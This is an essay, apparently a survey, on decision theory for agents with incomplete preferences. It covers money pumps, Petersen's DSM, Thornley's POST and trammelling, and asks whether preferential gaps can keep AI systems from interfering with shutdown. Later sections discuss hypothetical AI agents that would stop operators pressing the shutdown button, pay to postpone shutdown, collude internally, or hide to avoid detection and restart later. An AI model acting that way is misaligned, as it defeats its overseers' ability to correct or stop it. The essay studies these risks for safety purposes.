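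When an agent has many gaps in its preferences at once, Wentworth and Lorell assume that it can make any contract it likes, and don't work out which rankings it would end up choosing among. On that assumption, "all we have left is a bargaining problem", and gains would go untaken only if the bargaining broke down. This supports the view that an agent with gaps would want to change, but it is little help in predicting what the agent would turn into, because two agents with the same gaps could strike different bargains and end up with different utility functions.

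Danan's *Randomization vs. selection* (2010) shows that an agent that systematically randomises between options it can't compare may fall into a money pump, and that it can avoid the loss by deliberately selecting one of them. The ice cream customer who flips a coin at every swap has this problem. John and David avoid it by drawing lots once to decide which vetoes to give up and sticking to the result.

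### Does the contract carry over to a single agent?

John and David are separate people who can bargain, whereas an AI system with gaps might have no parts that could bargain. Wentworth treats subagents as an easier way to think about the single agent. If the subagents would trade, he expects an agent with the same preferences to commit itself to acting in the same way. In a discussion beneath *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, he said he had never worked through the maths.

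We can treat John's and David's utilities as two scores that together represent one agent's preferences, as richness and freshness did for the ice cream customer. The randomised contract raises one score from 1.2 to 1.4 and the other from 2.6 to 2.8, so the agent prefers it to vetoing both trades, and no bargaining is needed.

Petersen asked Wentworth for a more demanding example, in which the agent itself, not just its negotiating subagents, strictly prefers the commitment to what it would do under Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), Petersen's rule for choosing among plans. The pizza contract doesn't show this, because Wentworth and Lorell compare it with the veto rule, not DSM. An agent that could plan from the outset and include drawing lots in its plans could follow the same policy without a contract.

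### What the argument assumes

Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge several assumptions, including that John and David agree about which offers are likely. If John thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the pair will hold mushroom, while David thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that it will hold anchovy, each expects to give way more often than the other. John would sign only if David gave up his veto at least four and a half times as often as John did, and David would sign only if he gave it up less than a quarter as often as John did, so no contract satisfies both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that people who disagree about the odds might be able to use bets or insurance to reach a deal.

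The same difficulty can arise inside a single agent. Bewley's agents have incomplete preferences because they are unsure of the probabilities, so the subagents that represent such an agent assign different probabilities to the same events. A lottery that keeps the chance of anchovy constant by one subagent's estimate will change it by another's.

Wentworth and Lorell also assume that John and David value each pizza only for its own sake. If many vegetarians were offering to swap their sausage pizza for mushroom, mushroom would have a high instrumental value (what an option is worth because of what it can lead to), even though John and David put a low terminal value on it (what it is worth in itself). Wentworth and Lorell think the argument should mostly carry over if one uses instrumental values throughout, but instrumental values change over time. Mushroom becomes less useful as the time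 left for trading runs out, or if the pair learns that there are fewer vegetarians than they thought.

The pair would therefore probably have to commit to a policy that responds to such changes, rather than to a fixed ranking. This brings the proposal closer to resolute choice than the word "completion" suggests. Such a policy might handle offers as they come without ever assigning fixed values to the toppings.

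The contract also needs suitable offers on both sides. If the pair never had a chance to swap mushroom for anchovy, David would get nothing in return for giving up anchovy. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the argument fails in that case.

A reader's comment on their essay suggests that subagents might have preferences about the deal itself, such as disliking the cost of coordinating or caring about how the lots are drawn. With odds of 0.2 and 0.8, each person gains only 0.2 from the randomised contract, so any larger cost would make them prefer to keep their vetoes. The subagents might then never combine into a single utility maximiser, even though each would have liked the resulting distribution of pizzas.

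Costs like these may explain why real markets don't seem to have completed their preferences. Most economists deny that such markets behave like a single utility maximiser. Wentworth and Lorell answer that a third party could then earn a share of the gains by arranging the missing contracts, and they ask why the economists haven't done so. They expect most of the work to be designing contracts with obvious benefits and marketing them. An AI system that could edit its own decision procedure might avoid much of that work, so today's markets are weak evidence about what it would do.

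### Is the veto rule to blame?

Four months before *Why Not Subagents?* appeared, Thornley pointed out in a footnote to *There are no coherence theorems* that an agent following the veto rule misses out when the single-souring pump runs in reverse. John and David make the same mistake when they refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy on the way to pepperoni. If they can see both offers coming, they can accept the anchovy and then swap it for pepperoni without completing their preferences. On this view, the loss comes from applying the veto rule one step at a time, not from the gap in their preferences.

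Petersen makes a similar point in a comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. He says Wentworth and Lorell implicitly assume that the agent looks only one step ahead and gives up its current option only for one it prefers. Since agents with incomplete preferences can choose in other ways, they don't have to maximise utility to avoid dominated strategies.

Looking ahead is not quite enough when the pair gets only one offer, as it does with odds of 0.2 and 0.8, because a pair that holds mushroom has no later chance of getting pepperoni. The pair gains by choosing a policy before knowing which pizza it will have, and then sticking to it. This could be hard for two people, since John's utility drops from 2 to 1 whenever he has to accept anchovy in place of mushroom. A single agent with the same preference gaps would find it easier. It has no preference between anchovy and mushroom, or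 between anchovy and pepperoni, so following the policy never requires it to act against a preference. But it must choose the policy in advance, which an agent that judges each step alone would not do.

Wentworth and Lorell noticed this problem. They describe their agents as inconsistently myopic, because John and David ignore the future when they trade but consider it when they sign the contract. One solution is to make the agents far-sighted throughout by using instrumental values, although Wentworth and Lorell don't work this out in detail. They also suggest that the foresight could come from outside the agent. The preferences of an agent that will trade short-sightedly might be shaped by a designer, by evolution, or by stochastic gradient descent, which trains a neural network by adjusting it in small steps to improve its results.

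If a designer or training process supplies the foresight, the agent itself doesn't need to see a reason to complete its preferences. A designer who gave an AI system a preference gap so that it would leave its shutdown button alone might keep the gap even if the system missed some trades. Training would not keep the gap for that reason, and whether it removed the gap would depend on which behavior was rewarded.

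Wentworth has also questioned how much small examples can show. In a discussion with Thornley, he argued that they implicitly assume most trades never come up, and that the problems they illustrate should matter much less in a larger world with many more opportunities to trade. Petersen replied that his own results about agents with gaps hold regardless of the decision problem's size or complexity.

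## Can an agent with gaps avoid exploitation without changing its preferences?

When an agent has a preference gap between two options, its preferences don't determine which one it chooses, and its losses depend on the rule it uses to choose. Coin flips and the veto rule both work badly. Philosophers and AI safety researchers have proposed better rules that don't change the agent's preferences. These rules prevent more of the agent's losses the more it can remember and foresee.

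### Remembering what one turned down

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley proposes that an agent with gaps should never choose anything it ranks below an option it has already turned down. An ice cream customer who swaps mint choc chip for pistachio has turned down the mint choc chip. If the shop then offers plain mint for the pistachio, the customer refuses, because they prefer mint choc chip to plain mint. If they flip a coin at the first offer, they end up with mint choc chip or pistachio half the time each, just like a resolute customer. But a resolute customer has to see both offers coming to make a plan, whereas someone following Thornley's rule can refuse the plain mint even if the offer is a surprise.

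The rule also defeats the Precaution Money Pump, which works because a planner that refuses free pistachio might later pay a penny for it. Under Thornley's rule, the planner won't pay, because it prefers the free pistachio it turned down to pistachio that costs a penny. A planner that knows it will follow the rule can refuse the first two offers and be sure of getting one of the cones for free.

If an agent's preferences are transitive, the rule never makes it choose an option when it prefers another one on offer. Suppose the customer has turned down mint choc chip, so the rule forbids plain mint but allows pistachio. If they preferred plain mint to pistachio, they would also prefer mint choc chip to pistachio, and the rule would forbid pistachio too. The rule therefore changes what the customer does only when they have a gap between a forbidden option and an allowed one.

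The customer also doesn't have to remember every flavour they refused. If they rank a flavour below plain mint, they also rank it below mint choc chip, so someone who has refused both only needs to remember the mint choc chip. An agent that satisfies POST and can rank all trajectories of the same length would only need to remember, for each length, the best trajectory it has turned down.

Memory is not enough in the reversed pump, where a customer holding plain mint can get mint choc chip only by first trading for pistachio. If they know only about the first offer, they may refuse it, since they don't prefer pistachio to plain mint. To avoid the loss, they need to know that pistachio leads to mint choc chip, so that they can count mint choc chip among the things they would be turning down.

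### Choosing among whole plans

Petersen's rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality (DSM), is for agents that look ahead in this way. The agent uses strong maximality to compare plans, each specifying what to do at every point it might reach. Richard Bradley (2015) proposed strong maximality in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for agents whose preferences may be neither complete nor transitive.

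Like ordinary maximality, strong maximality first eliminates every option to which the agent prefers another. It then eliminates every option that the agent finds exactly as good as an eliminated one. Suppose the shop adds a lemon sorbet, which the customer finds exactly as good as plain mint, and the customer has a gap between the sorbet and mint choc chip. With all three on the menu, ordinary maximality allows the sorbet because the customer prefers nothing to it. Strong maximality eliminates it because the customer finds it exactly as good as plain mint and prefers mint choc chip to plain mint. If the customer's preferences were transitive, they would prefer mint choc chip to the sorbet, and the two rules would agree.

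Bradley proves that strong maximality always leaves the agent something to choose if and only if its preferences are Suzumura consistent, meaning that no cycle of them includes a strict preference. Walter Bossert and Kotaro Suzumura showed that an agent's preferences can be completed if and only if they meet the same condition. Petersen's results assume Suzumura consistency, so they apply to agents that could complete their preferences but have not.

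DSM adds a tie-breaker. At each point, the agent finds the strongly maximal plans among those still open to it. It then drops any it ruled out earlier, when it had more options, provided that others remain.

In the single-souring pump, the customer starts with three plans: keep the mint choc chip, swap it for pistachio and stop there, or swap again for plain mint. They rule out the plan that ends with plain mint and may follow either of the others. If they take the pistachio, mint choc chip is no longer available, so plain mint and pistachio are both strongly maximal. But the customer ruled out plain mint at the start, so they keep the pistachio.

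DSM also prevents exploitation in Hammond's pump, in which one counter sells mint choc chip and half-melted pistachio and the other sells fresh pistachio and plain mint. Before choosing a counter, the customer rules out the half-melted pistachio and the plain mint. They must then choose the mint choc chip at the first counter or the fresh pistachio at the second.

A customer following DSM can reconsider at every step and switch to any other plan that was acceptable at the start and is still open, whereas a resolute customer has to stick to their plan.

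### What Petersen proved

An opportunistic agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. Such an agent is also unexploitable, and Petersen calls it invulnerable. *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* contains six propositions about when agents with gaps have these properties.

| Proposition | How the agent chooses | What it faces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Myopic, with strong maximality | Certainty | No pump can force a loss |
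| 2 | Naive, with DSM | Certainty | Opportunistic |
| 3 | Naive, with DSM | Uncertainty, if chances don't depend on the agent's later plans | Its later choices agree with its earlier assessment of its plans |
| 4 | Sophisticated, with strong maximality | Certainty | May accept a loss |
| 5 | Sophisticated, with DSM | Certainty | Opportunistic |
| 6 | Sophisticated, with DSM | Uncertainty, even if chances depend on the agent's later plans | Follows only plans that are strongly maximal among those it can carry out |

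By Proposition 2, a plan that an agent finds acceptable now will remain acceptable to it, and any plan it accepts later was acceptable to it earlier. Under certainty, each plan leads to a single outcome, so the agent is in effect choosing among outcomes. Each step closes off some outcomes and opens no new ones. Strong maximality rules out an outcome only because of others on the menu, so shortening the menu can remove a reason to rule something out but can't create one. An outcome that was acceptable at the start therefore stays acceptable for as long as the agent can reach it.

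For the other half of the proof, suppose that an outcome the agent once ruled out now looks acceptable, as plain mint does when mint choc chip is no longer available. The agent got here by following an acceptable plan, so that plan's outcome is still available and still acceptable. The tie-breaker favours it over the ruled-out one. The agent can therefore only end up with something that was acceptable at the start.

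Proposition 4 shows why a sophisticated agent needs DSM too. Suppose the customer must either take mint choc chip or go on to a second counter that sells lemon sorbet and plain mint. They reason backwards by Rabinowicz's procedure, which considers each way of settling a tie and then picks among the solutions. At the second counter, they are indifferent between sorbet and plain mint. If they assume they would take the sorbet, they may go on, because they have a gap between sorbet and mint choc chip. If they assume they would take the plain mint, they should take the mint choc chip now. The remaining solutions are sorbet and mint choc chip, and nothing rules out the sorbet because plain mint is no longer among the options. Strong maximality would have ruled it out if the customer had compared all three flavours at once. Petersen traces the problem to this difference between local and overall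 comparisons, and Proposition 5 shows that DSM removes it. In this example, transitive preferences would remove it too.

Under uncertainty, the naive agent's guarantee holds only if the probability of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do after it. Petersen points out that this restriction has nothing to do with gaps, since naive agents with complete preferences need it too. Sophisticated agents using DSM don't need it. Petersen's example is a version of Newcomb's problem, devised by Brian Skyrms and Gerard Rothfus, in which the agent can see what is in the boxes. In such problems, a predictor puts a million dollars in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a further thousand dollars untouched after seeing the million, so the chance of finding a full box depends on what the agent would do next.

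In Newcomb's problem, a sophisticated agent that knows it would take the extra thousand rules out any plan to leave it and chooses among the remaining plans. A resolute agent could stick to a plan to leave the thousand and be more likely to find the million, even though it would prefer to take both when the time came. Petersen gives no formal proofs for resolute agents because they avoid dominated plans by construction. This kind of resolute choice resembles what AI safety researchers call updatelessness.

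Petersen assumes throughout that the agent has precise probabilities. The theorem he uses to represent agents with incomplete preferences, also due to Bradley, allows imprecise probabilities, but he sets these aside to simplify the analysis. His proofs therefore don't cover agents like Bewley's, who have preferential gaps because they are unsure of the probabilities.

Petersen continues this work in *Dynamic Choice without the Completeness Axiom*, which Petersen lists as forthcoming in *Theory and Decision*. According to its abstract on PhilPeople, doubts about completeness can conflict with the demand for consistency over time even when preferences never change. The paper looks for the most permissive preference-based rule for agents whose preferences are incomplete but transitive.

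### Gambles between options the agent can't rank

Whether an agent passes up a gain also depends on which gambles it prefers, and philosophers disagree about this when the agent's preferences have gaps. Suppose the shop owner flips a coin to decide which of two closed boxes gets a pistachio cone and which gets a mint one, then adds a penny to the left box. The left box gives the customer the same chances of each flavour as the right one, plus a penny. But whichever way the coin landed, the customer has no preference between the contents of the two boxes, because a penny is too little to make them prefer one flavour to the other.

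*Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that in cases like this, called opaque sweetening, the customer must prefer the left box. A rival principle, statewise maximality, allows them to have no preference, since the right box never contains anything they rank below what is in the left box. A customer who followed statewise maximality could take the right box a hundred times and give up a hundred pennies for roughly the same mix of flavours.

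Petersen's agents would choose the left box. In the framework he uses, an agent prefers one gamble to another if every utility function that represents the agent gives the first a higher average utility, and the extra penny raises the left box's average under every such function. The results about DSM therefore depend on the left box being the right choice.

### What each rule requires

The table shows what an agent needs to follow each rule and how often it ends up with plain mint if it flips a fair coin whenever the rule leaves a choice open.

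| Rule | What the agent needs | Plain mint in the single-souring pump | Plain mint in the reversed pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip at each offer | Nothing | 25% | 50% |
| Veto rule | Knowledge of what it holds | 0% | 100% |
| Thornley's rule, one offer at a time | Memory of what it turned down | 0% | 50% |
| DSM | Foresight and a record of which plans it ruled out | 0% | 0% |
| Resolute choice | Foresight and the ability to stick to a plan | 0% | 0% |

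Foresight is the hardest of these to guarantee, because real agents don't know every offer they will get. In the reversed pump, a customer who follows DSM but doesn't know that pistachio leads to mint choc chip may keep the plain mint and regret it. Petersen replies that complete preferences wouldn't help, because a customer who was indifferent between plain mint and pistachio would be just as likely to keep the plain mint. The problem is the customer's missing information rather than the gap. For agents that discover new options along the way, he extends DSM with a requirement never to pick something if they knew they could have had something better before. This is close to Thornley's rule, so an agent whose foresight fails can still rely on its memory.

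Relying on memory also makes planning harder. *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* notes that resolute choice depends on facts outside the part of the problem that still lies ahead. Dynamic programming, the standard shortcut for long sequences of choices, finds the best way to finish from each point and reuses that answer however the agent got there. If the right choice between pistachio and plain mint depends on whether the customer once had mint choc chip, one answer no longer covers every case, so the shortcut becomes at best an auxiliary tool. A designer could restore it by including the record of past refusals in the agent's present situation, but the agent would then need a separate answer for each possible record.

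The method Thornley describes for training a POST agent also limits its memory. It gives the agent a lower reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and hides the lengths it chose before. The agent therefore can't simply alternate between long and short trajectories, and its best strategy is to choose at random. This is compatible with Thornley's rule, which could operate within a single episode while the training hides earlier ones. But developers would have to make the agent remember offers within an episode and choose at random across episodes, and check that it had learned both.

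### Should the past affect the choice?

Suppose two customers are each choosing between pistachio and plain mint. The first has just walked in, and the second has traded mint choc chip for the pistachio. Under Thornley's rule and DSM, the first may take either, while the second must keep the pistachio. Resolute choice can also require them to act differently, depending on what they planned.

Gustafsson thinks this can't be rational, since the two customers have the same options ahead of them. Thornley summarises the premise as the claim that it is irrational for your preference between options to depend on the past. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson adds that the problems with using resolute choice to escape money pumps become clear once you spell the approach out in detail.

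One could reply that the second customer's preferences have not changed. They still have a gap between pistachio and plain mint, and only their way of settling it has changed. Petersen takes this view of DSM, which he says never requires an agent to choose against its preferences. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, also argues that an agent can have incomplete preferences and still choose rationally over time. He uses a puzzle about someone choosing between a scuba diving holiday and a safari they can't compare, and concludes that the relationship between an agent's preferences and what it may rationally choose is subtler than people usually assume.

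This reply is harder for Thornley to use because he defines preference by behaviour. On that definition, an agent that would reliably keep the pistachio prefers it to plain mint, so the second customer's preference has changed because of what happened earlier, which is what Gustafsson objects to. The change also raises the worry Petersen calls trammelling, that an agent's gaps might in effect shrink over many choices.

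Letting the past affect present choices may be a sensible response to gaps, rather than a peculiarity of artificial agents. In *Decisions, history, and incommensurate value*, Toby Handfield observes that prominent decision rules for agents with incomplete preferences leave them open to money pumps over time, and considers strategies that depend on history, such as sticking with the status quo. *Choices without preferences* (*Psychological Review*, 2025) uses incomplete preferences to help explain several apparent anomalies in human choice, including the sunk cost effect, in which people persist with something because they have already paid for it, and coherent arbitrariness, in which people's first valuation of something is arbitrary but their later ones are consistent with it. A customer following Thornley's rule behaves much like this, choosing arbitrarily between pistachio and mint choc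 chip and then making later choices that fit.

Thornley wants to build agents that allow shutdown, and doesn't try to show that Gustafsson is wrong about rationality. For this purpose, it matters only whether an agent can make a plan and stick to it, which Thornley calls "undeniable". If developers can train agents to do this, money pumps give the agents no reason to complete their preferences.

This seems right as a response to the claim that money pumps would force a capable agent to change, although it depends on the training working. The usual doubt about resolute choice is whether people can keep to a plan once they would rather abandon it, as when a dieter wants cake. An agent with gaps never faces this conflict if its preferences are transitive and it knows where each choice leads. Any outcome it came to prefer to the planned one was available from the start, and it would not have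 chosen a plan that it ranked below another.

The remaining risk is that an agent that reasoned well about philosophy could come to agree with Gustafsson that past offers are irrelevant, and stop following its rule even though nothing tempted it to. It would then be vulnerable to money pumps again and have a reason to complete its preferences.

### Why not build an agent with complete preferences?

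Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, argues that we can't infer that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility simply from the premises that it will avoid exploitation and that avoiding exploitation requires acting this way. Petersen's results give one reason to reject the second premise, since an agent that follows DSM avoids exploitation although no single utility function represents its preferences.

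Some critics accept these results but doubt that they matter much. They argue that anyone who can build an agent that follows DSM could just as easily build one with complete preferences, which wouldn't need such a rule. The agent with complete preferences is also simpler, because it can rank its options with one utility function and doesn't need to record what it ruled out. Developers who look only for the most powerful agent they can find will probably get this kind. Thornley has conceded that this could well be right.

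This is a claim about which agents developers are likely to produce, whereas Thornley's argument is about what happens after they have produced one with gaps. Developers who wanted an agent to be neutral about its shutdown button would have a reason to do the extra work. The objection would be more serious if training gradually removed the gaps because maintaining them took extra memory or computation, even though they caused no losses. Petersen's propositions are about how well an agent chooses, and don't cover the memory and computation needed to store and run its decision procedure.

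The critics also point out that if DSM imposes no disadvantage, a powerful agent following it will tend to get what it wants, which may not be what people want. Thornley accepts this for trajectories of the same length, and relies on the gaps between trajectories of different lengths to keep the agent from resisting shutdown. So a rule that protects the agent from money pumps is useful for preventing shutdown resistance only if it leaves those gaps in place.

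## Does avoiding exploitation complete the preferences anyway?

An agent that follows DSM can look as if its preferences have no gaps. Once the ice cream customer has swapped mint choc chip for pistachio, they refuse plain mint every time, just as they would if they preferred pistachio to it. Petersen considers the worry that after enough varied choices, an agent with gaps would act exactly like one with complete preferences. He calls this trammelling.

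If trammelling made an agent act on a complete ranking, the agent would gain nothing by building a successor that had one. Developers who relied on a preferential gap to keep an AI system from interfering with its shutdown button would lose that safeguard, even if the system never rewrote itself or built anything.

### What the customer may do and what they do

Petersen's first reply, written with Eric Chen as part of *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, starts from Richard Bradley's distinction between the choices an agent's preferences permit, those they require, and the one the agent makes. A customer with a preferential gap between mint choc chip and pistachio may choose either. Choosing pistachio shows only that it was acceptable to them, and they might choose mint choc chip if offered the same two cones tomorrow.

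Suppose the customer has swapped mint choc chip for pistachio and the shop now offers plain mint. The swap fits only those completions that rank pistachio at least as high as mint choc chip, and all of these rank pistachio above plain mint. An observer can therefore predict that the customer will refuse by treating them as if they had such a ranking. Petersen and Chen accept this and think it harmless, because the customer ruled out plain mint before making the first swap and is now only carrying out the plan. Similarly, anyone who sees Petersen's mule set off towards the hay can tell where it will end up, even though it could equally have set off towards the water.

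Further offers don't change this, as long as the customer thought them possible. A plan covers what to do if each offer comes, so later choices belong to the same decision problem. Any narrowing happened when the customer compared their plans at the start.

Petersen also gives a reader an example of choices that no complete ranking predicts. In ice cream terms, suppose the customer buys two cones. At the first counter they choose between plain mint and pistachio with nuts, and at the second between mint choc chip and plain pistachio. They prefer pistachio with nuts to plain pistachio, have gaps between the flavours, and judge each cone separately. Three pairs are acceptable:

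- plain mint and mint choc chip
- pistachio with nuts and mint choc chip
- pistachio with nuts and plain pistachio

They would not buy plain mint and plain pistachio, because pistachio with nuts and mint choc chip would improve on both.

A customer with complete preferences who found all three pairs acceptable would have to be indifferent between them. Plain mint would then be as good as pistachio with nuts, and plain pistachio as good as mint choc chip. But pistachio with nuts is better than plain pistachio, so plain mint would be better than mint choc chip, which contradicts the customer's preference for mint choc chip.

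Any one of these pairs fits some complete ranking, so an agent with complete preferences could have made the same choices on a single shopping trip. That is not true of a customer who comes back often and sometimes buys each of the three pairs. The reader's conclusion that gaps help us predict agents but don't help us build safer ones therefore doesn't extend to repeated choices like these.

### Offers the agent did not foresee

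The argument about plans fails if the agent receives offers it never considered. Suppose the customer thinks the shop sells only mint choc chip and pistachio, and takes the pistachio. The shop then offers to swap it for plain mint. Had they known about all three flavours, they would have ruled out plain mint at the start, but instead they faced two separate choices with a gap in each. If they reliably refuse the plain mint to avoid ending up with something worse than the mint choc chip they could have had, the gap between pistachio and plain mint has in effect closed. Petersen counts this as trammelling.

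Petersen extends DSM to agents that discover new options along the way, and this version does require the refusal. It ignores better options if the agent learns too late that it could have reached them by another route.

The table shows when an agent's gaps can shrink, according to Petersen.

| What the agent foresees | Can its gaps shrink? | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Every choice and its result | No | Argument about plans |
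| Every possible choice, with probabilities | No | Argument about plans |
| Every option, but not every choice | No | Proposition 7 |
| Neither every option nor every choice | Yes, within limits | Propositions 8 to 10 |

Petersen warns that the argument about plans is conceptual, not a formal result. Readers who doubt it can rely on the propositions instead. Whenever the propositions guarantee that a choice stays open for an agent that will face surprises, it also stays open for an agent that knows what is coming.

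Proposition 7 covers surprises that bring no new options. Suppose the customer knows about all three flavours, takes pistachio, and then finds a counter that will swap it for mint or mint choc chip. Pistachio and mint choc chip are both still acceptable, and plain mint is still ruled out. The customer has found a new way to get the same flavours, which gives them no new reason to reject any flavour.

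New options cause more trouble, especially if the agent's preferences are not transitive. The customer from earlier finds lemon sorbet exactly as good as plain mint but has a gap between sorbet and mint choc chip. If they know only about sorbet and mint choc chip, they may take the sorbet. When the shop then offers plain mint, strong maximality applied to all three flavours rules out both sorbet and plain mint, the only two they can still have. A customer with transitive preferences would have taken the mint choc chip, so Petersen assumes transitivity for the remaining results.

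### Two flavours in three sizes

Suppose the shop sells mint and pistachio in one, two or three scoops. The customer prefers more scoops of the same flavour, but has a gap between any amount of mint and any amount of pistachio. The mint options form a comparability class, which is a group of options in which the agent can compare any two, but can't compare any of them with an option outside the group. The pistachio options form another.

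The customer starts by knowing only about the two-scoop cones and takes the pistachio. The shop then makes a series of unexpected offers.

| Customer holds | Shop offers | What the extended rule allows | What the customer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two scoops of pistachio | One scoop of mint | Refuse | Refuses |
| Two scoops of pistachio | Three scoops of mint | Either | Swaps |
| Three scoops of mint | Two scoops of pistachio | Either | Refuses |
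| Three scoops of mint | Three scoops of pistachio | Either | Refuses |
| Three scoops of mint | Two scoops of pistachio | Refuse | Refuses |

The third and fifth offers are the same, but by the fifth the customer has turned down three scoops of pistachio, so they can no longer accept two. Each time they learn of a better cone in one flavour, they stop accepting smaller cones of that flavour in exchange for the other. Eventually they will accept only three scoops of either, and no further offers can remove the choice between those two.

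This is an instance of Proposition 8, which guarantees that the agent remains free to choose among available options whenever it can't compare them with one another and prefers no other option to any of them. By Proposition 9, there are always at least as many such options as comparability classes, so here, with two classes, there are at least two. A corollary, which Petersen elsewhere calls Proposition 10, covers cases where only some of the best options are available. If the best options from two classes are available, the agent can still choose freely between at least two options.

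In a talk at Oxford, Petersen (2024) described this as an upper bound on how far the rule can make an agent's behaviour fit a complete ranking. The propositions guarantee that a minimum number of options escape trammelling, but that number can be small. The six cones have nine gaps, one for each mint-pistachio pair, and only the gap between the two largest cones is safe from trammelling. If each flavour came in a hundred sizes, there would be ten thousand gaps and still only one would be safe.

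If an agent satisfies POST and can rank all trajectories of the same length, each length is a comparability class. The agent can always choose freely among the best trajectories of each length, but it may lose the freedom to choose between other trajectories of different lengths. Suppose it turns down a ten-step trajectory that earns a hundred dollars, then unexpectedly has to choose between earning one dollar in ten steps and one dollar in eleven. If it has never known of a better eleven-step trajectory, it must take the eleven-step one. To an observer, this would look like a preference for later shutdown.

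Propositions 9 and 10 also assume that if an agent can compare X with Y and Y with Z, it can compare X with Z. The original ice cream customer violates this assumption. The customer prefers both mint and pistachio to mint with raisins but can't compare mint with pistachio, so the flavours don't divide into separate classes of comparable options.

A POST agent passes the test only if it knows when shutdown will come. Suppose a coin flip decides whether shutdown comes early or late. One gamble pays three dollars either way, and another pays five dollars if shutdown is early and two if it is late. The agent prefers both to a gamble that pays one dollar either way, but it has a gap between them because the second does better if shutdown is early and worse if it is late. Propositions 7 to 10 leave out chance events. Petersen suspects that including them would not change the main conclusions, but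 leaves this for later work. An agent with a shutdown button will usually be unsure when someone will press it, so this is a serious limitation.

### Does the completion happen at the start?

In a comment on the post, Wentworth objects that Petersen has defined trammelling in a way that misses the problem. As Wentworth understands DSM, the agent picks a plan at time zero and from then on acts as if it had complete preferences that fit the plan, so he thinks DSM just moves all the trammelling to the start. He doesn't think it helps that nobody knows beforehand which plan the agent will pick, because one could equally say that an agent whose preferences fill in over the years isn't trammelled if nobody knew which way they would go.

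He applies this to the shutdown button. An agent might have a preferential gap between plans in which someone presses the button and plans in which nobody does. If it picked one of these plans and carried it out whatever happened, it would either make sure someone pressed the button or stop the operators from pressing it.

Petersen replies that he uses "trammelling" to mean that repeated choice shrinks the set of acceptable options. Picking a plan doesn't shrink the set. A customer who takes pistachio from a menu of three flavours might take mint choc chip from the same menu next time, and an agent choosing among plans could likewise pick a different one.

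He explains that the set matters for shutdown because an agent with several acceptable trajectories doesn't mind which of them it gets, or how probability is spread among them. It therefore has no reason to shift that probability by interfering with the button, as it would if only one trajectory were acceptable. But he agrees with Wentworth that having several acceptable options is not enough to make an agent allow shutdown, and Thornley's proposal adds further conditions.

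Putting a price on switching shows how much depends on those conditions. Suppose the customer holds pistachio and can switch only to mint choc chip, for an extra penny. They still have a preferential gap between the two options despite the penny, so DSM lets them pay. By the same reasoning, DSM alone would let a POST agent pay to postpone shutdown, because POST gives it a gap between the shorter trajectory and the longer, costlier one. DSM would forbid paying only if the agent could have had the same longer trajectory for less.

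### Can one agent trade its completions?

Wentworth also describes the agent as two subagents, one that wants the button pressed and one that wants it left unpressed. They might strike a deal like John and David's pizza contract, so that the agent sometimes tries to get the button pressed and sometimes tries to prevent it, depending on which subagent has more to gain. Picking a plan at the start would not stop them, because they could make the deal before picking. Petersen answers that his results apply to a single agent with a single set of preferences. He accepts that collusion would be a major obstacle for anyone who built an agent out of subagents.

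Another commenter thinks the agent can collude without having any subagents. An agent with gaps in its preferences has several possible completions. The ice cream customer has five, since pistachio can rank above both mints, below both, between them, or level with either. The commenter suggests that such an agent could notice this and look for trades that are better under some completions and worse under none. Petersen had argued that a DSM agent can't do better by its own preferences, so it has no reason to bind itself. The commenter replies that this may be true only because the agent is already making such trades.

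The pizza example with odds of 0.2 and 0.8 shows that this can happen, if we again treat John's and David's utilities as one agent's two scores. Without drawing lots, the agent can accept both swaps (anchovy for mushroom and pepperoni for anchovy), only one of them, or neither. None of these four plans beats another on both scores, so DSM permits them all. But if the agent can also draw lots, DSM rules out refusing both swaps, because the randomised contract beats that plan on both scores.

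The same reasoning rules out every plan that has some chance of refusing each swap, because the agent could improve both scores by slightly raising its chance of accepting anchovy and raising its chance of accepting pepperoni by a quarter as much. Every remaining plan always accepts at least one particular swap. The agent therefore reliably chooses anchovy over mushroom or pepperoni over anchovy, despite having a gap in both pairs.

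So Petersen is right that the agent has no reason to sign a contract, since it can adopt the same policy by following DSM. But the commenter is right that following DSM can have the same effect as a deal between subagents. In this case, DSM rules out refusing trades in both directions, which is how a designer would want the agent to behave around a shutdown button. Thornley replies that interfering with a button uses up resources, which bears on whether a POST agent would ever have such trades available.

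The commenter's example is the reversed money pump, where DSM requires the customer to choose pistachio over plain mint, despite the gap between them, because pistachio can lead to mint choc chip. The commenter imagines an AI system similarly going inactive to avoid detection, after arranging to restart in better circumstances. The system would miss a sure gain if it refused to cross the gap, and if it went ahead, it would act as cooperating subagents would.

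Petersen replies that the customer can end up with either pistachio or mint choc chip, and has no reason to favour one over the other. The commenter ends the exchange by objecting that the first choice is still forced, because the prospect of mint choc chip makes the customer reliably choose pistachio over plain mint. An agent that started out running, and broke ties in favour of staying on, would take whatever steps led to the best outcome it could foresee in which it stayed on, including stopping people from pressing the button.

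### Two meanings of preference

Wentworth eventually traced part of the disagreement to the word "preference". He had been thinking of revealed preferences, which an observer infers from behaviour. Petersen starts with underlying preferences and adds a rule for choosing, and the resulting behaviour may suggest preferences that differ from the underlying ones. *Choices without preferences* also separates the theory of preference from the question of how to choose when preferences don't settle the choice.

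For shutdown, Wentworth wants the gap to be in the agent's revealed preferences, so that the agent actually turns down chances to cause or prevent a press of the shutdown button when they would require giving something up. He mainly asks whether capable DSM agents would keep this revealed gap in a realistic environment, without artificial limits on their actions or opportunities.

Petersen replied that choices often don't determine preferences. Someone who picks pistachio may prefer it, be indifferent, or have a preference gap, and when outcomes are uncertain the choice also depends on their beliefs. One test for a gap is whether the agent is both useful and willing to shut down. In his propositions he instead used whether the agent may choose arbitrarily, because he wanted results that didn't depend on the rest of Thornley's proposal. He saw no sign that trammelling made DSM a problem for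 shutdown, but he hadn't yet worked out how an agent that followed both DSM and Thornley's other principles would behave. He said he would work on this, and his exchange with Wentworth ended there.

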